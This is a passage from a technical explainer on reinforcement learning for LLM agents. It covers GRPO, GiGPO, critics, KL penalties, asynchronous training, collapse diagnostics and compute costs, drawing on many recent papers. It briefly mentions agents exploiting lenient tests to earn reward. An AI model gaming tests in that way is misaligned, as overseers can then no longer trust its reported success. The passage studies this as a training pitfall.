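δₜ = rₜ + γV(cₜ₊₁) − V(cₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at that step. Generalised advantage estimation combines the surprises that follow an action:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the critic gives the leap-year repair a 25% chance of success at the start, 50% after the agent reads the right file and 80% after its first edit, and that a second edit makes the tests pass, for a reward of 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, the three actions receive credit of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, the improvement that immediately followed each one. With λ = 1, they receive 0.75, 0.50 and 0.20, the final reward minus the prediction made before each action. Raising λ makes the credit depend less on the critic's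 accuracy and more on the actual outcome, including the luck in it.

The critic takes a lot of memory and compute, since it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train for language models, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token and the critic must learn to predict it from every earlier token.

### GRPO and the comparison within a group

GRPO dispenses with the critic and takes its baseline from the group of attempts at the same task. Its advantage for attempt i is

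Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the attempt receives this value. Suppose that two of eight attempts at the leap-year bug succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
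|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The formula also shows why the model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. Each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, but software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so the division is defined and all eight advantages are exactly zero.

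GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, but these matter only when the model has changed since it made the attempts. *DeepSeekMath* updated the model only once per batch, so every ratio was 1 and GRPO reduced to REINFORCE with a group baseline. With 64 answers to each question, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt than PPO, since comparing the answers is its only source of information. But it removes one of the three sets of weights that PPO keeps in memory.

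### What changes when the attempt has many turns

An agent's transcript mixes text from the model with text from its tools. As in the imitation stage, trainers leave the tools' text out of the loss, using a mask that multiplies each token's term by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 if a tool did. This matches the derivation, where the environment's terms dropped out of the gradient. Without the mask, a successful attempt would train the model to write test logs, and a failed one would make it worse at predicting them.

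The same care applies to the critic, because a prediction made in the middle of a test log concerns text that the model did not choose. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore link the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next when assigning credit. The command's result still affects the credit, because the critic has read it by the time it makes the next prediction.

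An action is a string of tokens, so its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. *Reflect-RL* (Zhou, Du and Li, 2024), an early use of multi-step policy gradients with a language model, simplified this by listing every valid action in the prompt so that the model could choose one with a single token. Listing every action is possible in a small game but not for an agent that writes its own commands.

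In a long attempt, a single reward also has to cover many actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a software-repair setup in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an attempt fails, GRPO penalizes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of sensible actions after it equally.

Even so, GRPO assigns some credit statistically. If all eight attempts in the group with two successes begin by running the tests, and the attempts carry equal weight in the loss, that action receives two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which cancel exactly. If both successes and only one failure then read the right file, reading it receives a net push of +2.89. Pushes on useless actions therefore cancel out when those actions are equally common in successes and failures, while useful actions are reinforced. This is less reliable later in the attempts,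 when no two transcripts are alike and a useless command may appear in just one success. GRPO then reinforces that command by chance, and only a large number of attempts can average out the error.

Zhang argues that the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of actions, so the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one. If noise is measured by standard deviation instead of variance, the same argument gives a factor of ten. In this simplified picture, the trainer needs about 100 times as many attempts for the same precision under either measure.

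Differences in length also distort the update. *DeepSeekMath* averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so a failure of 40,000 tokens gets the same total penalty as one of 4,000, and each of its tokens gets a tenth as much. As a result, training can discourage long failures less strongly than short ones. Dividing each attempt's total loss by the same constant gives all tokens equal weight, but the longest attempts then dominate the update.

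### Giving individual turns their own credit

A trainer could measure the value of a turn directly by returning to that point, trying another action and comparing the results, but environments are hard to copy. Four new continuations from each of 64 turns would also require 256 more partial runs for one attempt. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses far less computation by comparing actions within existing attempts. When an agent attempts the same task eight times, it often returns to the same web page or room, so these attempts contain different actions from the same state.

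Their method, GiGPO, collects these actions into a second set of groups and adds two advantages together:

A = A(whole attempt) + ω · A(action compared with others from the same state)

where ω is a weight, set to 1 in their experiments. For the second term, each action's score is the discounted reward that followed it. On a shopping site, for example, an agent opens the second product in the search results, goes back, opens the first product and buys it, which is correct. Another agent clicks "next page" from the same results and fails. With γ = 0.95 and one step between opening the first product and the purchase, the scores are 0.95 for the first product, 0.86 for the second and 0 for "next page". Subtracting their mean of 0.60 gives +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The order is right, but the mistaken click still earns positive credit, because the agent recovered from it.

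Feng and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models with the same settings for every method and averaged the results over three random seeds. The 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on the household game ALFWorld was 77.6% with GRPO and 90.2% with GiGPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the success rates were 66.1% and 75.2%. GiGPO's extra calculations took 0.54 seconds of a roughly 363-second iteration, or 0.15%, although the paper gives the share as below 0.002%.

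GiGPO works when states recur, and in ALFWorld more than 65% did. An agent that edits software rarely produces exactly the same repository twice, and if no state recurs, GiGPO becomes GRPO. Matching states approximately has its own risk, because the same summary of a state can describe different remaining problems, as *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out. For instance, two agents may have the same file open when only one has fixed a function that the file depends on. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) gives an ALFWorld example in which GiGPO rewarded a detour more than any other action in the attempt. The paper uses the example to motivate a rival method, but the shopping calculation shows how a detour can be rewarded in this way.

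A learned critic doesn't need repeated states, because it can generalise from similar ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of five methods in *VETTA*, training each themselves for 150 updates. They used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and ScienceWorld, a text game about doing simple experiments. On Sokoban they compared a sparse reward with a dense one that also scores intermediate steps.

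| Method | Where the credit comes from | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole attempt | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | Whole attempt and repeated states | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| PPO across turns | Critic, for each token | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | Critic, for each turn | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | Critic, for both | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

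Rewards for intermediate steps more than doubled GRPO's success rate on Sokoban but lowered GiGPO's by 16 points, so the gains from better rewards and better credit assignment aren't simply additive. The largest consistent gain came from a critic that evaluates whole turns. VETTA's lead over Turn-PPO is smaller and less certain. Chen and colleagues designed VETTA and chose one of its settings separately for each benchmark. Their error estimates come from repeated tests of finished models, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

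VETTA uses the critic's turn-level advantage to set the average credit for a response, then adjusts individual tokens up or down around that average. On WebShop, adding the turn-level and token-level advantages directly gave 55.0% success, while centring the token-level advantages on zero first gave 72.8%. The critic can also be much smaller than the policy. Keeping only 2 of its 28 layers cut its computing time by about 90% on two benchmarks, and the agents trained with it did slightly better. This weakens the case for choosing GRPO to save computation.

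Hou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about turns. They reported that a critic with one prediction per step did worse than a critic with one per token. Their tasks were software repair and mathematics with a Python tool, where a single response can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, and they pretrained their critic on a large amount of data. Either difference could explain the disagreement. On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, their method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved GRPO. The 2.8-point lead is 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so chance could account for much of it.

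Designers can also use rewards to assign credit to individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a model scores each step of a solution, the scores are normalised across the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. *LOGIGEN* (2026) uses progress rewards to adjust GRPO's advantage at each turn. Other methods assign credit using the model's own predictions. *AgentOPSD* (2026) compares the probability the model assigns to a turn with and without privileged information, and uses the difference as evidence of the turn's importance.

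Scores like these can be useful for training even when they don't measure what an action caused. Zhang constructs a case where two worlds would produce identical logs, although the same action helps in one and hurts in the other. A method that uses only the logs could not tell them apart, but one that restores the environment and tries both the action and an alternative could. PROVER, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combines the two approaches. A judging model picks a segment that looks decisive, and new continuations from the real environment determine how much credit it gets, which avoids testing every turn.

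### Holding the model near its starting point

Many recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. For a single response y with reward r(y), the objective becomes

E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. RLHF needed the penalty because a policy that moves too far from the reference model can learn to produce bad responses that the learned preference model scores highly. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while *DeepSeekMath* adds it directly to the loss, with β set to 0.04.

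This objective has an exact solution. Define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is π\* itself:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

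The optimum therefore reweights the starting model. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the starting model succeeds with probability p, the best policy succeeds with probability

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

| Success rate of the starting model | Best policy with β = 0.2 | Best policy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
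| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A response that the starting model never gives has probability zero in the optimum too, whatever its reward. The formula also preserves the proportions among equally rewarded responses. If one in ten of the starting model's correct repairs uses a library function and the rest write out the leap-year rule by hand, the optimum has the same ratio, even if the library version is easier to maintain. With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum of penalised training is therefore the starting model with most of its failures removed.

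For an agent, the formula applies to whole attempts only if the environment always responds the same way to the same actions. Otherwise, the policy can reweight its own actions but not the environment's random responses, and the expected future reward minus future penalties replaces r at each step. The formula describes the optimum of the objective, but it doesn't determine what a particular run will learn. Real training stops well before that optimum, and because all responses share the same weights, reinforcing one can make others more likely, including some the model has never tried.

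Updating the reference model during training loosens the limit. *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative version periodically replaces it with the current policy, and Zhang and colleagues list a later method, ProRL, that also resets it. If each round reached its optimum, n rounds with the same reward would weight each response y by π₀(y) · exp(n r(y)/β), the same as dividing β by n. Rare successes could then become common, but responses that start with zero probability would stay at zero.

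Many recent recipes drop the penalty. The original reason for it is weaker when tests provide the reward, because a test suite doesn't become unreliable on unfamiliar text as a learned preference model does, though an agent may still find ways to exploit the tests. The penalty also works against long training runs, which are meant to change the model's behaviour substantially. Computing it requires keeping the reference model available and running it on every attempt. Clipping only partly replaces the penalty, because it limits each update but not the total change from the reference model. For example, twenty successive increases of 20% would multiply an action's probability by about 38.

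Restricting which weights can change may keep the model near its starting point with less computation than a penalty. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each the product of two much thinner matrices, whose width is called the rank. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters this way without a penalty. Accuracy held up and training took less time, though models with a higher rank moved further from their starting point. The result may not carry over to long agent training, because these were short runs on reasoning tasks and the supporting theorem covers a single-layer network.

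In 2025 experiments by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in policy-gradient training even at rank 1. This suggests that little in the model has to change during reward training. That is plausible because a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information per attempt, far less than the text of a demonstration.

### The variants in use in 2026

Most current methods keep the basic update and repair one part of it.

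| Method | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Uniform groups waste computing, and clipping holds back rare actions | Replaces uniform groups with new samples and raises the upper clipping limit |
| Dr. GRPO | Dividing by length and standard deviation distorts the weight of attempts | Removes both divisions |
| GSPO | Ratios for single tokens are noisy | Uses one ratio for the whole response |
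| GMPO | A few extreme ratios dominate the average | Replaces the arithmetic mean over tokens with a geometric mean |
| GiGPO | Every turn gets the same credit | Compares actions taken from the same state |
| SAO | A group has to wait for its slowest attempt | Uses one attempt per task and a learned critic |

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit, which matters most for rare actions. With the usual limit of 20%, an action's probability can rise from 1% to only about 1.2%, or from 80% to 96%, before the incentive to increase it further disappears. The higher limit lets the probability of unusual but successful actions rise more.

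Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation because it gives more weight to very easy and very hard tasks. Without the division, the absolute advantages in a group with one success in eight attempts add up to 44% of the total for a group with four successes. With it, they add up to 66%. Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO with and without the division and found that the better choice depended on the task. With the 7-billion-parameter model, removing it raised success on WebShop from 72.8% to 75.2% and made almost no difference on ALFWorld.

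GSPO and GMPO use the geometric mean of the token ratios, which limits the effect of any single token. If one token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, its ratio is 3, even though the response as a whole has hardly changed. If the other 999 tokens in the response have ratios of 1, the geometric mean is only 1.001. For agents, a whole attempt may be too large a unit and a token too small, so *CAPO* (2026) calculates both the credit and the ratio for each complete action.

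SAO, the method of Hou and colleagues, brings back the critic that GRPO removed. Agents' attempts vary so much in length that the fast ones in a group must wait for the slowest to finish, and by then the model may have changed. SAO instead trains on each attempt as soon as it ends, and ignores any token whose ratio has moved too far in either direction. Because it has no group to supply a baseline, it depends heavily on its critic, which it updates twice for every policy update. Z.AI used SAO to train GLM-5.2, its open model with 750 billion parameters. Other single-attempt methods avoid training a critic alongside the policy. *SPO++* (2026) describes one that carries forward evidence from earlier attempts at the same task and another that uses a frozen general-purpose model to predict success.

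Hou and colleagues' critic needed extensive pretraining, and its weights are not public. *Li²SAO* (2026) tested a lightweight copy of SAO without that pretraining. The copy did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning but better on agent tasks, and it fell well behind early in training, while the critic's predictions were still poor. The paper proposes starting with GRPO's group comparisons, training the critic on the same attempts, and switching to single attempts once the critic's predictions are good enough.

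## Running the training at scale and what it costs

Much of the engineering behind agent training deals with the uneven length of attempts, the same problem SAO addresses. The software has to run hundreds of attempts at once, each in its own environment, without leaving expensive hardware idle. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes coding runs in which a single update can require 512 environments at once, eight for each of 64 tasks. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks per batch, and an attempt could last 200 turns.

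The environments run on ordinary processors, while the model runs on GPUs. For a model with N weights, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* counts about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to update the model on it. Generation is still often the slow part, because the model writes one token at a time and waits for its tools. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning reaches 5% to 20% of a GPU's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on eight GPUs, using six of the GPUs for generation.

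### Slow attempts, stale data and rounding errors

In a synchronous run, the trainer waits until every attempt in the batch has a score. If seven attempts at the leap-year bug take five minutes and the eighth takes forty, most of the hardware sits idle for thirty-five minutes. An asynchronous run keeps generating attempts while the trainer updates the model, and the generators receive new weights after each update. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared two asynchronous methods on mathematics problems. One generated a large batch and made several updates from it, and the other streamed attempts to the trainer continuously. Both approached about the same final score, but streaming needed much less compute to get there.

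Asynchrony makes the training data stale. If an update takes 12 minutes, an attempt that lasts 40 minutes may begin under one version of the model and end three versions later. The probability ratio ρ partly corrects for this, but the correction gets noisier as the versions diverge, so developers usually limit the lag. Khatri and colleagues got their best results by letting the trainer run at most eight updates ahead of the generators.

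Poor scheduling can also make data stale. Liu and colleagues' original software sent every request from an attempt to the same generator, however busy it was, and at one point a single generator held 186 requests while the others held 8. Training can't use a group until all its attempts are finished, so a few slow attempts pushed whole groups past the limit of four updates. Spreading the groups evenly across generators cut the attempts discarded per update from 27 to 0.8 and the time per update from 22 minutes to 11.6. Generators also store intermediate calculations for text they have already processed, and after an update these come from the old weights. Earlier researchers had found that reusing them was mostly harmless in single-turn reasoning, but it changed the next-token probabilities in Liu and colleagues' model, so they recompute the stored calculations after each update.

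The generator and the trainer are separate programs that round numbers differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. A discrepancy of 1% in the same direction on every token would compound to a factor of about 21,000 over a thousand tokens. When Khatri and colleagues had both programs compute the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, the success rate the run was approaching rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger gain than most changes to the algorithm itself have produced.

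### One run from start to finish

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete coding run. The run started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open, instruction-tuned model with 72 billion parameters. In a ReAct loop with tools for shell commands, searching and editing, the starting model solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Its main problem was formatting, as it often described a command without marking it as one or issued several commands in a turn that allowed only one.

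The tasks came from SWE-rebench, a collection of 21,336 real problems in Python projects. Golubev and colleagues removed tasks that required the agent to guess a particular name, tasks whose repair changed more than seven files or at least 500 lines, and tasks that a language model had rated as unclear or badly tested. They also ran the tests 50 times and dropped any task with inconsistent results. These filters left 7,249 tasks.

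For the imitation stage, the starting model attempted each task ten times with a demonstration in its prompt. About 9% of the attempts (6,548) passed. One round of fine-tuning on these successes, excluding the turns that had caused format errors, raised the score to 20.5%.

Reinforcement learning then used DAPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Each iteration drew 300 tasks and made ten attempts at each, or 3,000 in all. An attempt of n steps earned

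R = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) − (n − 10) / (T − 10)

where T is the maximum number of steps and the penalty applies only from the tenth step. With T = 40, a success after 25 steps earned 0.5, and one that used all 40 steps earned nothing.

When progress slowed, they began a second stage, raising the context from 65,000 to 131,000 tokens and setting T to 80. They dropped tasks that the model now solved about two thirds of the time or had never solved, and drew 100 per iteration from the remaining 2,028. They also doubled the batch size to 256 and lowered the upper clipping limit from 30% to 26%. A success after 25 steps now earned 0.79, so the reward favored short attempts less strongly, which may partly explain why attempts grew longer in this stage.

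| After | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | Within ten attempts | New tasks from May | New tasks from June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Imitation | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| First stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage. The value of the second stage is less clear, because the final model was tested with a longer context than the earlier models, and scores on the new tasks hardly changed.

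The run was synchronous and used 128 H200 GPUs. Each attempt also needed half a processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory, so running all 3,000 at once would have taken 1,500 cores and about 6 terabytes. Halfway through, an upgrade to the generation software switched on filters that stop the model from choosing very unlikely tokens. Test scores rose at first but fell after five to ten iterations, because the attempts no longer came from the distribution that the update formula assumed. Performance recovered once the team turned the filters off. The team also warns against the common practice of discarding attempts that overrun the context, because many of those attempts were stuck in a loop, and without them the model never received a penalty for looping.

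### A 2026 run on eight GPUs

Liu and colleagues' best run with a small model shows how much the starting point had changed a year later.

| | The 2025 run | The 2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Preparation | Fine-tuning on 6,548 of its own successes | None beyond the developer's own training |
| Tasks | 7,249, then 2,028 | 7,500 |
| Attempts per task | 10 | 8 |
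| Longest attempt | 40 turns, then 80 | 100 turns |
| Schedule | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
| Hardware | 128 H200 GPUs | 8 B200 GPUs |
| SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% to 39.0% | 47.4% to 65.0% |

The 2026 model has one eighteenth as many parameters, yet its starting score was higher than the 2025 model's final score. Liu and colleagues had already reached 62.0% in an earlier run on 3,606 unaltered tasks. They used SWE-bench Verified to pick the best checkpoint, which slightly inflates the score on that benchmark, but the model also improved from 37.9% to 59.7% on the separate SWE-Bench Pro V2.

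However, starting scores depend heavily on the test set-up. The larger Qwen3.5-9B reached 56.4% in mini-swe-agent only after He and colleagues' training, but it scores 56.2% in Liu and colleagues' scaffold without that training. Gains from different reports therefore can't be compared directly.

### How runs fail and which curves show it

A simple way to check supervised training code is to see whether it can memorise a small data set. Liu and colleagues built an equivalent test for agents by training for many passes on 160 tasks that their model had solved at least once in four tries. Two public training recipes climbed to about 70% and then became unstable, and one collapsed by the eleventh pass.

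The scaffold was part of the cause. When the model wrote a malformed tool call, the scaffold returned a hint and let it continue, and if the attempt then succeeded, training reinforced the malformed call along with everything else. Giving such attempts no reward held the score at 74.5% until another collapse began at the 42nd pass. The program that read the tool calls had been silently repairing some malformed ones. Checking the model's raw output prevented that collapse, and with the fixes for stale and mismatched data, the score reached 95.8% after more than 200 passes.

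The long test matters because early progress mostly reflects how fast a model learns, while the level it settles at also depends on how fast it forgets. If in each pass the model learns a share g of the unsolved tasks and forgets a share d of the solved ones, the share of tasks it can solve levels off at g / (g + d). With g = 10% and d = 2%, it levels off at about 83%, and a longer run won't take it past that.

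*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied collapse in small, fully controlled settings. A model with half a billion parameters was trained on three games: a choice between two uncertain payoffs, the box puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice. A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on WebShop. Each batch held 16 attempts at each of eight tasks, with at most five turns per attempt. On the payoff game and Sokoban, performance improved and then collapsed with both PPO and GRPO, though somewhat later with PPO. Performance on WebShop kept improving, probably because the model was already fairly good at it.

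Early transcripts from the payoff game contained varied reasoning, but later ones repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training reinforces a line of reasoning that happened to earn a reward, so the model produces more of it and soon has little else to learn from.

The earliest warning of collapse was usually a fall in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task. In a Frozen Lake run with PPO, the spread dropped at update 40 and the average reward collapsed at update 90. On Sokoban, both fell together around update 10, so there was no warning. Sudden jumps in gradient size came later, and runs rarely recovered after them. A falling spread can also mean that the model is mastering its tasks. With pass-or-fail rewards, the spread equals √(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.5 to 0.22 as the success rate p rises from 50% to 95%.

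Training on only the three quarters of tasks with the widest spread delayed the Frozen Lake collapse from update 100 to 140, and training on only the top half prevented it. Agents that collected new attempts for every update learned faster than agents that reused a batch five or ten times. On Sokoban, the agent's reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates, and an agent trained without any reasoning did about as well. These are tiny models playing short games, so the exact timings won't carry over to large runs, although the late collapses Liu and colleagues saw on real software look similar.

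Entropy, the usual measure of variety, can miss another kind of failure. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found models whose reasoning stayed varied but stopped depending on the task, as if an agent began every repair with a new wording of "I should look at the files carefully". They split the variety of the reasoning Z into two parts,

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

where H(Z | X) is the variety among attempts at one task X, and I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which task it belongs to. To estimate the latter, they check which of the batch's prompts makes a passage of reasoning most probable. If the reasoning is generic, the right prompt wins only by chance, or 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. This kind of measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while for entropy the correlation was slightly negative. A correlation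 of 0.39 is modest, but entropy pointed the wrong way.

Training reward can also understate a drop in performance. In the 2026 run, Liu and colleagues retired a task once the model solved it in all eight attempts, and counted it as solved from then on. The score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at update 250 and fell 8.6 points over the next 200 updates, while the training reward fell by only 3.4%. When they retested retired tasks, the average reward fell from about 0.95 at update 350 to 0.85 at update 500. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks showed almost no forgetting.

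The reward can also be high because the tests are too lenient. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with stricter tests. By update 250, the copy trained with the original tests had mastered 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the copy trained with stricter tests. But on SWE-bench Verified, the copy trained with stricter tests reached 59.1% by update 200, while the other copy never exceeded 55.5% in 350 updates.

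| Curve | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average training reward | A plateau or fall | Forgotten tasks and lenient tests |
| Spread of rewards within a task | A sudden drop | Mastery looks the same |
| Entropy | Erratic changes | Varied but generic reasoning |
| Gradient size | Sharp jumps | Often too late to save the run |
| Generator–trainer mismatch | A steady rise | Faults in the tasks or rewards |
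| Success on held-out tasks | A fall from the peak | Too expensive to check at every update |

### Training without a reset between tasks

All these runs gave every attempt a fresh environment, which isn't always practical. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes returning to the phone's home screen between attempts and doing a full reset only occasionally, because a full reset takes several minutes. Files and clipboard contents from one attempt can therefore carry over to the next.

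People also use agents for many tasks in one long session. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running existing benchmarks with and without resets. In GAIA2, a simulated phone with email, calendar and contacts, an agent worked through up to 20 tasks, and its changes persisted from one task to the next. In SWE-Bench Pro, it repaired up to 40 bugs in a row. Its conversation and personal files carried over, but each repair began from the correct version of the repository.

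Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well as they did on separate tasks, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average. All three wrote 20% to 60% fewer output tokens because they reused what they had already learned or built. Some of what they reused was faulty. One agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts and kept using it in later tasks. Scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything, though harder tasks may account for some of the difference.

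All three models did worse on SWE-Bench Pro when sessions could keep up to 900,000 tokens of history instead of summarising it.

Froger and colleagues then trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, in sessions of this kind. Each training example began with about 100,000 tokens of the original model's earlier work, including its mistakes. This text stayed fixed during training. The model then continued from that point eight separate times, working through six more tasks each time. The reward for each task depended mostly on its own result (weighted 85%) and partly on the average result of the tasks after it.

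Over three passes, the average training reward rose from 0.232 to 0.443 (91%) in these sessions and from 0.537 to 0.555 (3%) when the model did the same tasks separately. The percentages exaggerate the contrast because the sessions started much lower, but the absolute gain was still more than ten times as large. The model mostly had to learn to work in a cluttered session, since it had little left to learn about the tasks themselves.

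Training used only office tasks, so SWE-Bench Pro tested whether the skill carried over to programming:

| Training | Separate tasks | One long session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | 20.2 points |
| Separate tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | 21.9 points |
| Separate tasks, each after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | 6.3 points |
| Six-task sessions without the history | 47.6% | 36.9% | 10.7 points |
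| Six-task sessions after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | 6.0 points |

The long history accounts for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. Training on six tasks in a row mainly reduced the agent's output tokens, by 21% to 41% compared with history alone. A developer who can't run long sessions could therefore get most of the accuracy gain by placing old transcripts in front of ordinary tasks.

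### What a run costs and how results grow with compute

At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, a small reinforcement learning run now costs under $1,000 in computing time. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) reports 168 to 401 GPU-hours for each run on a 9-billion-parameter coding agent. The 14-billion-parameter run in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* used 64 older GPUs for six to eight days, or 9,200 to 12,300 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $20,000. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without an imitation stage, took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or about $200,000. These figures exclude the cost of environments, staff and failed runs.

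A developer can divide a fixed budget in many ways. Wilhelm (2026, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go*) separates spending on generating attempts, updating the model and computing rewards, and notes that a larger model gets fewer attempts or updates for the same money. Testing every option at full scale would cost far more than the run itself, so developers want to predict the results of a long run from short ones.

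Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this problem. They describe the success rate R on held-out problems after an amount of compute C with an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Take R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours as invented values. The success rate is 0.455 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.548 after 8,000 and 0.592 after 32,000. Each fourfold increase buys less than the one before.

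This curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, closely predicted the results up to 100,000. A comparison of many recipes showed that some choices changed the ceiling, including the numerical fix and CISPO, which limits the weight of an unusual token, whereas PPO's clipping can drop the token altogether. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, the penalty for long answers and how advantages were normalised, mostly changed how quickly the run approached its ceiling. A recipe that leads early can therefore end up behind, so a short trial that compares only final scores may pick the wrong one.

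The ceiling A applies to a particular model and set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. Khatri and colleagues studied mathematics and some programming problems, where the model gives one answer and no environment responds, so whether agent training follows the same curve is an open question.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small networks, not language models, on two video games, the shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. Average game scores did not grow smoothly with compute, so the researchers compared the trained agents using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On Craftax, ten times the compute added about 224 Elo points, so the agent trained with more compute would get the higher score about 78% of the time. Scaling laws fitted on small runs predicted results at up to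 a hundred times the compute.

Despite this regular trend, the best model size for Craftax did not always increase with the budget. Zheng and colleagues connect this to ray interference, in which practicing skills the agent already has interferes with learning new ones, so progress comes in plateaus and jumps. They conclude that scaling laws need not exist for every environment. This concern seems relevant to language model agents, whose tasks often require several distinct skills before they earn any reward.

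### The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

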